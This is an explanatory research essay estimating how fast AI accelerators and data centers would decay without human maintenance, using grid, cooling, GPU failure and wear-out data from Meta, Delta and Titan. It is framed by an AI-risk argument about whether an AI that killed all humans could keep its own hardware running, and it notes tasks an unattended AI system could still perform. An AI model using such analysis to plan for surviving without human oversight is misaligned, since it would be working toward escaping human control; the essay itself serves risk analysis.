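# How long AI chips and data centers would keep working without human maintenance

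## Defining the question and the parts that must keep working

Modern AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each has its own memory and circuit board. Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centers, where people maintain the chips, the servers, and the buildings' power and cooling systems. Estimating how fast the number of working accelerators would fall without maintenance is a problem in reliability engineering, the discipline that predicts when equipment fails.

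The question matters to debates about AI risk. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in an essay that an AI system that killed all humans would probably doom itself, because people run its power stations and make its spare parts and chips. The strength of that argument depends partly on how long the existing machines would last.

### Three kinds of absence

"Without human maintenance" can mean at least three things, and the answers differ by a lot.

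In *total absence*, nobody works anywhere, including at power stations and on the grid. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company left out on-site generators and backup batteries for the GPUs at Fairwater, a large data center near Atlanta, because it judged the local grid reliable enough. The GPUs there stop almost immediately when the grid fails, so in total absence most of the site would not still be computing after five years, however low the chip failure rate.

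In the *powered but unattended* case, electricity, water and network service continue but nobody enters the data center. A forecast about the grid is the wrong guide to how long the computers would last in this case, because cooling can fail while the power is on. On the eve of Thanksgiving 2024, an air conditioning unit failed at an older data center of the University of California, Riverside. UC Riverside's *Staff Spotlight* (2025) credits a mechanic, Ryan Glaze, with saving the supercomputer inside. Glaze stayed behind to supervise the placement of two rented trailers with a generator and large cooling units, whose ducts ran down flights of stairs into the server room. In an unattended data center, nobody would have brought in the trailers, even if the electricity had stayed on.

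In the case *tended without new parts*, people or robots do the upkeep, but no new chips or spare parts arrive. They can work on a broken cooling unit, and they can repair a server with a dead power supply and eight good GPUs by taking a power supply from a server whose GPUs have died. An estimate for the unattended case would be too pessimistic here, because it would count that server as lost at the first fault. Today's repair records would give too optimistic an estimate, because new spare parts are still available today.

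The AI Impacts essay cites both the grid's dependence on people and a GPU lifetime of about five to seven years, without fully separating the scenarios in which each matters. The grid matters most when no people are left, because its failure could stop the GPUs long before they reached that age. The lifetime figure, if correct, matters only if somebody or something keeps the power on.

### From the grid to the chip, and the heat back out

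Electricity reaches a large AI data center over high-voltage lines. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on supercomputers, traces the power supply of the Fairwater data center in Georgia to a 230-kilovolt line whose nearest power stations burn coal and gas. Transformers then lower the voltage in steps. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives the voltage supplied to the site as 34.5 or 13.8 kilovolts and puts the next step down as close to the computers as possible. Switchgear, a bank of heavy switches and circuit breakers, divides the current among circuits and disconnects any circuit that develops a fault.

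In a conventional design, power next reaches the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the building running after grid power fails until its generators start. IEEE's *Data Center Power* treats backup generation as a system running in parallel with this main path. From the UPS, distribution units and overhead metal bars called busways carry the current to the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers.

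AI sites vary widely in how much backup power they have. Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta has none for its GPUs. Microsoft puts the site's power availability at 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes without power a year, but that figure assumes people are running the grid. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, Lockwood reports an application to build a 360.5-megawatt gas-fired plant as backup. That plant would supply power during a grid failure for as long as gas kept arriving.

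A rack at Fairwater holds up to 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, or nearly 2 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the rack's other equipment. The *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common rack in an operator's facility draws 11 kilowatts on average. Most experience of how server rooms age therefore comes from equipment that draws much less power.

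Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. A cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid, sits on top of each accelerator. Pumps push the liquid around a loop, usually through a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet that transfers the heat to a second loop serving the whole building. According to ASHRAE, liquid captures about 85% of the heat from a rack of this type. The water can enter at up to 45°C and return at up to 65°C. With that 20-degree rise, a 140-kilowatt rack needs a continuous flow of about 1.4 liters of water per second. Fluidstack's *Staff Mechanical Operator* (2026), a job advertisement from a company that builds AI data centers, warns that "minutes of cooling loss mean thermal shutdown" for GPU clusters at these densities.

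The building must then get rid of the heat. A chiller does this with a refrigeration cycle. A cooling tower evaporates water that someone has to replace. A dry cooler is a big radiator with fans. It needs no compressor and almost no water, but it works only when the outside air is cooler than the liquid. Fairwater's sites rely mainly on closed loops that reuse the same liquid, and Microsoft designed the first fill to last more than six years. Closed loops still contain a lot of hardware. According to figures Lockwood collects, the Wisconsin site alone has 72.6 miles of mechanical piping. It also has 120 miles of underground medium-voltage cable.

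An accelerator needs the whole power path and the whole cooling path to work at once. For most work, it also needs a network switch and storage to read data from. At Fairwater, the storage is in a separate, air-cooled building.

### What the staff do in an ordinary week

Few people work in data centers. Industry representatives told JLARC, the research arm of Virginia's legislature, that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has around 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors. Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* reports that the much bigger Abilene campus is expected to have 300 permanent jobs.

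Job advertisements are the easiest way to see what the work involves, though they give little information about how many hours each duty takes. OpenAI's *Site Operations Technician* walks through the halls, network rooms and utility areas looking for anything abnormal, receives deliveries and coordinates contractors. Its *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute*, in Abilene, diagnoses difficult hardware failures, arranges repairs and replacements with Oracle and the manufacturers, and plans the stock of spare parts. Fluidstack's *L2 Data Center Technician* does more manual work, replacing server components, network devices and power distribution units, and running copper and fiber-optic cable. Fluidstack's mechanical operators look after chillers, pumps and cooling loops, schedule preventive maintenance, and study trends in the sensor data to catch a degrading machine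 before it shuts down.

Software has taken over some of the diagnosis. An AI server contains more than 100 replaceable parts, and a single bad one can set off alarms in many others. A Korean news report by 최 (2026), *고장 난 GPU, AI가 먼저 원인 찾는다⋯구글, 서버 수리시간 18% 단축*, describes HardwareDx, a system Google uses to identify the part most likely to be at fault. Google compared HardwareDx with its older rule-based method over 2,567 TPU repairs and 225 repairs of machines with Nvidia's H100 GPU. Average repair time fell by 16.1% for the TPUs and 18.3% for the H100s, partly because there were fewer wrong guesses, each of which means repeating hours of tests. People still replace the part, so an AI system in an unattended building might identify exactly which cable had failed but have no way to replace it.

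Some maintenance repairs what has broken, and some (filters, alarms, coolant checks) prevents failures. If the staff leave, both stop. Failure rates measured in staffed data centers already reflect preventive work, so they probably understate how often equipment would fail in a neglected building, at least after the first months.

### Interruptions, failures and rates

Only permanent failures count as hardware decay, but they are easy to confuse with interruptions. A *permanent failure* is a fault that no reset, reboot or remapping clears, so somebody must replace the part or abandon it. An *interruption* is any event that stops a computing job, whether or not a part is broken. Meta's figures for training its Llama 3.1 model, which Lockwood reproduces, list 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Software bugs, which don't damage the chip, caused 54 of them. Another 32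 came from unplanned maintenance on the host machines, some of which would not happen if there were nobody to do it. The 148 listed under "faulty GPU" may not all be permanent failures either.

The *failure rate* is the pace at which the surviving parts fail. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, the handbook of the US standards institute, stresses that failed parts drop out of the calculation. If 10,000 accelerators have a failure rate of 1% a year, about 100 fail in the first year and about 99 in the second, because fewer are left to fail.

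NIST also distinguishes repairable systems from populations that shrink because nobody replaces failed units. A data center today is a repairable system because technicians replace failed GPUs, which restores the number in service. Without technicians and spares, the same data center becomes a shrinking population. The failure rate on the first day may be the same, but the losses accumulate.

The *annual failure rate* is the number of permanent failures per hundred parts in service per year. Engineers abbreviate it to AFR, but NIST uses AFR for "average failure rate" over any chosen period, so figures labeled AFR may not be comparable. Chip makers often use FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. A rate of 1% a year is about 1,140 FIT.

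*Mean time between failures*, or MTBF, expresses the failure rate as a length of time. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time is its reciprocal (US Army Corps of Engineers, *ETL 1110-2-560*, 2001). A rate of 1% a year gives 100 years. ASTM (2021), the standards body, reserves the term for repairable items. The usual name for parts that nobody repairs is mean time to failure, but data sheets don't always follow this distinction.

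The survival formula follows from the definition. Write r for a constant failure rate per year and S(t) for the share of parts still working after t years. Over a very short time dt the population loses r × S(t) × dt, since only the survivors can fail. A quantity that always shrinks in proportion to its current size decays exponentially:

S(t) = exp(-rt)

The rates in this table are examples chosen to show the arithmetic.

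| Annual failure rate | Mean time between failures | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Half have failed after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 years | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 95% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 14 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 90% | 61% | 37% | 14% | 7 years |

### Why an MTBF of 100 years does not mean a life of 100 years

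Even if the failure rate stayed at 1% a year forever, only 37% of the parts would last 100 years, because exp(-1) is 0.37. The bigger problem is that nobody has watched the parts for a century. An engineer can get an MTBF of 100 years by running 10,000 parts for one year and counting 100 failures, but that test doesn't show how often older parts fail. By the same arithmetic, ten-year-olds in a rich country have an MTBF of ten thousand years, because roughly one in ten thousand dies each year.

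The short test doesn't show how the failure rate changes with age. Over a lifetime, the rate tends to follow a bathtub-shaped curve. It starts high because of manufacturing defects, drops over the first weeks or months, and then stays nearly flat for a long period. The survival formula above describes only this flat period. Eventually the rate rises again as materials degrade, a stage called wear-out.

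Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* cautions that a manufacturer rarely has enough early and late failure data to draw the curve for a real product, so it is more a sketch than a measurement. The US Army Corps of Engineers says the flat stretch is much longer for electrical devices than for mechanical ones, so a constant failure rate is a more reasonable assumption for an accelerator than for the pump that cools it.

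To see how much wear-out can matter, take a part with a constant failure rate of 1% a year and add a separate wear-out process. NIST's rule for independent causes of failure is to multiply the survival shares. For wear-out, use a Weibull distribution, a standard formula in which the failure rate can rise with age: exp(-(t/12)^5), where the 12 sets the typical life in years and the 5 makes the failures bunch around it. (Both numbers are made up.) The combined survival is

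S(t) = exp(-0.01t) × exp(-(t/12)^5)

After three years this fleet has lost about 3% of its parts, and wear-out accounts for only a tenth of a percentage point of that loss. Almost any test would give an MTBF close to 100 years. After five years 94% of the parts still work, and after ten years 61%. After fifteen years only 4% still work, whereas the constant failure rate alone would predict 86%. A failure rate is therefore enough to estimate survival over the first few years, but an estimate for fifteen years depends on service life, meaning how long a part can physically do its work.

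### The quantity to estimate

The question is what share of the original computing capacity is still usable t years after maintenance stops. That share depends on how many accelerators survive, how many of the survivors can run, and how fast they run. Some surviving accelerators will be *stranded*, meaning that they still work but can't be used because a pump, switch or power supply has failed. An operator may also run the equipment below its rating to reduce wear. If 90% of the accelerators survive, a tenth of those are stranded and the rest run at 80% of full speed, the usable share is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%.

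For a single building, this share can fall to zero in an afternoon, as it would near Atlanta when the grid went down. For the world's stock, it would fall more gradually, because sites differ in their power supply, cooling and chance failures. Anyone who claims that "data centers would last" some number of years should specify which of the two they mean and how old the chips are at the start. We measure t from when the people leave, but wear-out depends on the age of the part, so a GPU that has already worked for four years starts with four years of wear.

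## Converting reported interruptions into a rate of permanent loss

The most quoted figure on GPU failures is the 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), attributes 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside the processor.

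Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days is equivalent to running 2,424 GPUs for a year, so the 220 GPU and memory events come to about 9 per hundred GPUs per year (220 / 2,424). People often quote this 9% as the annual failure rate of AI GPUs.

The counts are safer to use than the percentages. The paper gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts for all eighteen causes add up to 419, so the mistake is probably in the percentage. Working backward from 30.1% would give 126 faulty GPUs instead of 148, and a yearly rate of 8.2%.

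This is a rate of interruptions, not permanent failures, so a GPU that malfunctions twice can be counted twice. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the other interruptions. This is limited evidence that the hardware stayed healthy, because automation can keep a job going by moving it to other servers while the faulty ones wait for a technician.

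So 9% would be the replacement rate only if each of the 220 events had ruined a different GPU. (Meta lists another 48 interruptions under smaller GPU categories, such as on-chip memory and temperature sensors. Including them would raise the figure to 11%.)

### Why interruption rates differ so much

Other clusters had very different interruption rates, even after conversion to the same unit. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 11 months of data from two Meta clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, which together had about 24,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs and for training on about 100,000. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers 504 B200 GPUs,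 from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, that a group of companies used to train a language model in late 2025.

| Cluster | Source | Reported figure | Interruptions from all causes, per hundred GPUs per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 in 54 days | 17 |
| RSC-1, about 16,000 A100s | Kokolis and colleagues | 6.50 per 1,000 server-days | 30 |
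| RSC-2, about 8,000 A100s | Kokolis and colleagues | 2.34 per 1,000 server-days | 11 |
| Meta job on 32,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 per 1,000 server-days | 10 |
| Meta training on 100,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | one every 18 minutes | 29 |
| 504 B200s | Lablup | 17 in 55 days | 22 |

The conversion for the 32,000-GPU job assumes eight GPUs per server, as in the Llama 3 cluster. With four per server, the rate would be twice as high.

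Much of this variation has little to do with how fast GPUs fail permanently. On RSC-1, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand server-days. In late 2023 the main cause was a driver bug, which Meta fixed. In spring 2024 it was a new file system health check, which took servers out of service. A few months later, a handful of servers with bad network links raised the rate in both clusters. Kokolis and colleagues note that adding a health check tends to raise the apparent failure rate, because it reveals a problem that was probably already there.

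The same fault can also set off several alarms. On RSC-1, 43% of errors on PCIe, the connection between a GPU and its server, coincided with a report that the GPU had disconnected. A job that restarts on bad hardware can fail repeatedly, as when one job on 1,024 GPUs crashed and restarted 35 times.

Software accounts for an even larger share at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents over three months and 778,135 training jobs. Nearly 20,000 were errors in CUDA, Nvidia's programming layer, and another 9,582 were deliberate restarts to change code or data. GPU memory errors (188) and unavailable GPUs (76) together made up about 0.5% of the total. That probably understates hardware problems, because a failing GPU can look like a software bug. Engineers traced 62 illegal memory accesses in large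 jobs and attributed 41 to users' code and 21 to the infrastructure.

Engineering can lower the rate, as Meta's later data show. Faulty GPU processors caused 35% of the interruptions in the Llama 3 run but only 7.4% in the later 32,000-GPU job (50 out of 678). Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to fixes for specific failure modes and aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. Memory was the largest single cause in the later job, with 155 interruptions. Processor and memory faults together caused about 3 interruptions per hundred GPUs per year, a third of the Llama 3 figure.

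If GPUs were failing permanently at a rate of 9% a year, isolating the faulty ones sooner would reduce interruptions but not the number of permanent failures. Measuring that number requires a count of replacements.

### Six replaced GPUs

Such a count exists for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, ending in March 2025. They collected the error codes that Nvidia's driver writes to the system logs, merged repeats of the same error within five seconds of each other, and matched the errors to failed jobs.

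The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors and the H100s 1,821. Over the same periods, the staff replaced four A100s that would not start up and two H100s with uncorrectable memory errors, or about one replacement for every 2,800 errors overall.

The annual failure rates below are the number of replacements divided by the time in service. They are very uncertain because there were so few replacements. The last column gives 95% intervals, assuming that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. If the true rate were at the lower end of an interval, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many replacements as were observed. If it were at the upper end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer.

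| GPUs | Years of GPU service | Replaced | Annual failure rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 1,099 | 4 | 0.36% | 0.10% to 0.93% |
| H100 | 243 | 2 | 0.82% | 0.10% to 3.0% |
| Both | 1,342 | 6 | 0.45% | 0.16% to 0.97% |

The data don't support the conclusion that H100s fail permanently at twice the rate of A100s. If both models had the same true rate, at least two of the six replacements would still be H100s about 30% of the time.

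Delta's GPUs also ran under light stress. Liquid cooling kept the A100s at an average of 40°C and the H100s at 37°C, and neither model went above 49°C. Average GPU utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. Kokolis and colleagues report over 80% for Meta's research clusters, but their figure measures the share of the cluster that jobs had reserved, so the gap may be smaller than it appears. Meta's staff swapped GPUs on RSC-1 at about three times the rate on RSC-2, even though the two clusters had the same design and GPU model, possibly because RSC-1's jobs put a heavier load on the GPUs. It is therefore reasonable to allow for a factor of three in either direction when applying one site's replacement rate to another.

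The six replacements also don't include the earliest failures. Before Delta opened to users, its staff replaced hardware and fixed software during a testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent as they were later. After testing, the error rate rose and fell without a clear trend. This fits the flat part of the bathtub curve but doesn't show when the flat part ends.

### What clears a fault, and who has to do it

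Thousands of errors led to only six replacements because a GPU can recover in several ways. Cui and colleagues describe most of the steps below, which are listed in order from the mildest fault to the worst.

1. *Error correction.* The memory stores extra bits alongside the data. With these, the hardware can correct one flipped bit and detect two.
2. *Containment.* When the hardware can't correct an error, the driver stops the program that was using the bad memory address and puts that page of memory off limits. The GPU keeps working, but something has to start the program again.
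3. *Row remapping.* The GPU substitutes a spare row of memory for the faulty one. The change takes effect at the next reset. An A100 or H100 can do this up to 512 times.
4. *GPU reset.* This clears a hung control processor on the GPU, and most faults on NVLink, the high-speed connection between GPUs.
5. *Server reboot.* A GPU that has dropped off its connection to the server usually needs this.
6. *Repair by hand.* A technician reseats the GPU, cleans or changes a connector, or replaces the part.

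Only the sixth step requires physical work. Software can send the reset and reboot commands over the network. For the ten GPU errors in Lablup's data, Nvidia recommended restarting the program in two cases, resetting the GPU in six and rebooting the server in two. It did not recommend replacing the GPU immediately for any of them, though a fault that persists after the recommended action may still require a new GPU.

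Something has to send those reset commands. On Delta's A100s, the control processor failed 3,857 times, or about once every 25 days for an average server. More than 99% of those failures either recurred or left the GPU unusable until a reset. If every server failed at this average rate and nothing reset them, half would be out of action in 17 days. In practice, errors cluster on certain machines, so the decline would be slower. A data center that relied on people to type the commands would lose most of its computing capacity within months of their departure, even though almost all of its GPUs would still be in good condition.

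Recovery times also vary with the site's procedure for restoring a server. After a control processor failure in October 2022, Delta's staff let the other jobs on the server finish before rebooting it, and the server was out of use for 23 hours. After a contained memory error two years later, another server was back in use in two minutes.

Cui and colleagues estimate that A100 servers were available 99.4% of the time on average, and H100 servers 99.3%. They also simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 H100s at once. To keep running 99.9% of the time, the job needed 5% more GPUs in reserve when repairs took an average of 2.2 hours, and 2% more when they took five minutes. The size of this reserve depends heavily on repair time, and it is not an estimate of how many GPUs fail permanently.

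The third step, remapping, can run out of spare rows. An H100 at Delta has 2.4 times as much memory as an A100 but the same limit of 512 remappings. The H100s had about 10 uncorrectable memory errors per hundred GPUs per year, 3.2 times the A100s' rate of about 3. Of the 24 such errors on H100s, 16 led to a remapping and 8 to a failed remapping. Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to exhausted spare rows. The A100s had no failed remappings in 895 days.

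These figures suggest that failed remappings are confined to a few bad GPUs and don't mean the fleet will soon run out of spare rows. There were only 16 remappings among 608 GPUs, so nearly all of the GPUs had used no spare rows. Each spare row belongs to a particular bank of memory, so a cluster of faults in one bank can use up its spares while the rest of the GPU's spares are untouched.

The sixth step includes repairs that don't appear in a count of replaced GPUs. A GPU often drops off its connection because it is loose in its socket or repeated heating and cooling has damaged a contact. A technician may fix this by reseating the GPU. In an unattended building, the GPU would be lost if a reboot didn't help, even though nothing inside it had broken. Delta's A100s had ten of these errors. If each had resulted in the loss of a GPU, total losses would have risen from 4 to 14 and the annual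 rate from 0.36% to 1.3%.

The H100s had none in their much shorter period. They came in modules that combine the GPU with an Nvidia CPU, which may have removed some of the connections that work loose. H100s in ordinary servers may therefore not do as well.

### One GPU can produce most of the errors

In May 2022, while Delta was still in testing, a GPU memory error continued for 17 days because the monitoring did not trigger a reset, and it produced more than a million duplicate log entries. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same machine, describes the incident. It covered A100s and the smaller A40s from January 2022 to May 2024.

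Containment had failed to stop the error. Such uncontained errors, 38,905 in total, made up 61% of all errors in the data, but they occurred on only four of 848 GPUs, and one GPU produced 99% of them. Monitoring was as much at fault as the hardware. A rule that resets a GPU after an hour of repeated errors would have prevented most of the log entries, and a rule that retires a GPU after several failed resets would have taken one GPU out of service.

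The same concentration appears at a larger scale. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared memory errors on 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation at Delta and two US national laboratory supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter, using 67.77 million GPU-hours (about 7,700 GPU-years) of data. The rate of double-bit errors, which the hardware can detect but not correct, was more than 2,500 times as high on Polaris as on Delta.

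Differences in GPU quality could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Errors come in bursts. Polaris logged 39,144 double-bit errors on a single day in October 2023, and Perlmutter logged 1.4 million correctable errors, a fifth of its total for the study, on one day in August 2023. Delta had only two double-bit events in more than a year.

The share of GPUs affected is much more stable. In each of the three machines, fewer than 0.53% of GPUs had any double-bit error during the study. The shortest log covered 259 days, so that is at most about 0.75% of GPUs per year. Even if all of those GPUs had died, the loss from this cause would be of the same order as Delta's replacement rate. The comparison leaves out GPUs that die without a memory error, as Delta's four A100s seem to have done.

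Zhu and colleagues found no strong correlation between memory errors and temperature, power or utilization. This gives some reason to apply their results to busier sites, at least for memory. But their logs covered about a year or less of running time at each site, which is too short to show that heat is harmless over a whole service life.

Problems were also concentrated in a few servers in the Blackwell data. Over 73 days, three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the occasions on which operators kept a server out of a job. Operators repeatedly excluded two of the three because they had become slow. A slow server may emit no error code, but every other server in a training job has to wait for it. An automated operator could exclude all three permanently and lose 5% of its capacity, or give them less demanding work and lose much less. These B200s were in ordinary eight-GPU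 servers, so the data may not apply to the 72-GPU racks at sites like Fairwater.

### Wrong answers without an error message

All the steps above depend on faults being detected. In *silent data corruption*, a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error. The chip passes its health checks and is counted as a working accelerator.

Training makes this much worse because the GPUs combine their results at every step. Each group of GPUs computes a gradient, a list of proposed adjustments to the model, and the system adds the gradients together. Wan and colleagues point out that one corrupted gradient therefore reaches every machine in the job, and the adding hides its source. In one case at ByteDance, finding the faulty machines took more than eight hours of stress testing because the error depended on the type of data and did not recur reliably. When a model is answering requests,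 a bad GPU should corrupt only the answers it helps to compute.

In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from silent corruption or other numerical problems, such as results that were not valid numbers. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighboring parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

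Meta then wrote a tool that repeatedly runs the same short training task on a server, with all randomness switched off, and compares the results. A healthy server gives identical results each time. An AI system could run such a test without anyone in the building, and it would have to give up little capacity, since seven servers are about 0.2% of that cluster, assuming eight GPUs per server. An unattended fleet that never screened its GPUs would slowly accumulate bad ones, because no technician would be replacing them for other reasons either, and a large training run would become more likely to include one.

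### Errors that produce wrong rates

Some published estimates go wrong in the arithmetic rather than in the data. These are the mistakes to check for.

- *Dividing log entries by GPUs.* The 38,905 uncontained memory errors at Delta, spread over about 1,990 GPU-years, would make nearly 20 failures per GPU per year.
- *Confusing servers with GPUs.* The rate for RSC-1 comes to 237 failures per hundred servers per year. Treating each server as one GPU overstates the rate eightfold.
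- *Losing track of the period.* The 220 events in the Llama 3 run affected at most 1.3% of the GPUs, but that was in 54 days. Other sources give monthly rates.
- *Treating downtime as loss.* An availability of 99.3% means that a server is out of use for about ten minutes a day on average. It doesn't mean that 0.7% of servers die each year.
- *Counting only replaced parts.* This makes the rate too low for an unattended building, because it leaves out every GPU that a technician saved by reseating it or fixing a connector.

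The age of the GPUs can make the rate too high or too low. *GPU Useful Life*, a set of online research notes, cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel as claiming that 15% of deployed Blackwell GPUs have to go back to the vendor. The notes describe these as early failures that testing can screen out. The claim is second-hand, and 15% is a share of GPUs rather than a yearly rate, so it would be a mistake to project losses of 15% a year. Early failures still matter in a fast-growing fleet, where many GPUs are always new, because nobody would send the defective ones back if people left in the middle of the rollout.

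### A low, a central and a high rate

Reasonable annual failure rates are 0.5%, 2% and 9% for GPUs that are past their first months and in a building with power and cooling, where software handles the resets but nobody does repairs.

The low rate is Delta's 0.45%, rounded up. Using it means assuming that other sites put no more strain on their GPUs than Delta does and that almost no GPUs need hands-on repairs other than replacement.

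The central rate of 2% is a judgment between two estimates, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The lower estimate is 1.3%, which results from either tripling Delta's rate to allow for harder use or counting every dropped connection on its A100s as a lost GPU. The higher estimate, about 3%, rests on the very unlikely assumption that every processor and memory interruption in Meta's 32,000-GPU job ruined a different GPU.

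The high rate uses the Llama 3 figure without adjustment. There are too few published replacement counts to rule it out for every model and site, and one report from IBM suggests losses well above Delta's. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI models online through hardware failures, IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on its Vela and Blue Vela systems, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to eight-GPU servers and every failure had meant the loss of one GPU, 3–7.5% of GPUs would be lost per year. Some failures were presumably in other parts, so the true figure would be lower.

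| Case | Annual failure rate | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Central | 2% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| High | 9% | 91% | 76% | 64% |

The table uses the constant-rate survival formula, so it includes no wear-out, and it counts stranded GPUs as working.

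## Estimating how long accelerators last before they wear out

During the first two years of the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a GPU failure stopped a job about once every seven days. Titan had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, so about 0.3 per hundred failed each year, which is lower than Delta's replacement rate. Oak Ridge had replaced half of the GPUs within five years, although 98% would have lasted six years if the failure rate had stayed at 0.3% a year.

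Titan's GPUs had accumulated about 37,000 GPU-years by then, 28 times as many as Delta's in the last section. That sample was large enough, but it came entirely from young GPUs.

To detect wear-out, you need the age at which each part failed or left service, and the number of parts still running at each age. Then you can compare the failure rate of four-year-old parts with that of two-year-old ones. Wear-out is easier to distinguish from other causes of failure when parts of different ages share a building, because a software update or a hot summer affects all of them at once, while wear-out mainly affects the old ones.

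### What went wrong on Titan

The best long-term record of GPU lifetimes comes from the Titan supercomputer. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. Over that time, the machine needed three rounds of rework, two on the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* reports that in testing before Oak Ridge accepted the machine, Titan completed only 92–93% of its jobs instead of the required 95%, apparently because the solder on the motherboards contained too much gold.

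The circuit-board problem appeared later. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, dates the rise in failures to July 2015. At the peak, when Titan had been in service for 3.5 years, it was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. The table converts the paper's figures into annual rates.

| GPUs | Reported pace | Failures per hundred GPUs per year |
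| --- | --- | --- |
| All 18,688, first two years | one every 7 days | 0.3 |
| All 18,688, at the peak | 12 a day | 23 |
| 9,188 original GPUs, after the replacements | 5 a day | 20 |
| 9,500 replacement GPUs | 1 a day | 4 |

The last two rows come from round numbers in a scheduling example, and the 4 is probably too high. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports only a few failures among the newer GPUs. These problems are much too small to explain the jump from 0.3 to 23.

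*Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* attributes most of the GPU failures to a circuit-board resistor that was not sulfur-resistant, rather than to the processors themselves. Silver sulfide formed on the resistor and eventually broke the electrical connection. The damage was permanent, and the whole GPU module had to be replaced. This could happen even when the GPU was not running a job, because a current through the resistor was enough.

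Titan had a defect, so its figure of 3.5 years is a poor guide to how long other GPUs last. But the case is still relevant, because an accelerator lasts only as long as the shortest-lived part it needs to work, and that part may be a cheap one that nobody is monitoring. Titan's operators did not find the cause of the failures until late 2016, more than a year after they began to rise.

### Counting GPUs that people removed before they failed

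Min and colleagues studied the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 had an uncorrectable memory error, and 1,127 dropped off their connection to the server. Both were typical signs of the failing resistor. The other 15,099, or 78%, had no recorded failure of either kind.

Oak Ridge replaced about 9,500 GPUs, but only 4,220 of the older GPUs ever recorded a failure, so it probably removed more than 5,000 that had not failed yet. Nobody knows how long those would have lasted, so the data don't show that 78% survived.

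Statisticians call such units *censored*. The standard way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each unit as being at risk until the day it leaves:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all failure times up to t

Here d is the number of units that fail at a given time, and n is the number still in service just before it. In a group of ten GPUs, one fails in year two, leaving a survival share of 9/10. In year three, technicians remove four healthy GPUs, which doesn't change the estimate. In year four, one of the remaining five fails, so the share becomes 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%. Counting the four removed GPUs as survivors would give 80%, and counting them as failures would give 40%.

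The method assumes that the removed units were as likely to fail as those that stayed, which was not true on Titan. Nvidia used a model based on age, heat exposure and location to choose which GPUs to replace, and at the peak the model identified more than 90% of the GPUs that went on to fail. Removing the GPUs most likely to fail makes the survival curve for the whole machine too high from then on. Separate curves for each position in the machine should remove much of this bias, because GPUs of the same age in the same position had a similar risk of failure.

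Min and colleagues fitted Weibull distributions, the formula used in the first section to illustrate wear-out, while allowing for each GPU's position. They report a scale parameter of 0.20 for disconnections, which corresponds to an exponent of 5 (1 / 0.20). The failure rate therefore rises with the fourth power of age, so it is 16 times as high at four years as at two. For the main group of memory failures, the exponent is about 7. Because failure rates rise this steeply, the GPUs could run well for two years with little sign of the failures that followed.

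### Survival by position in the cabinet

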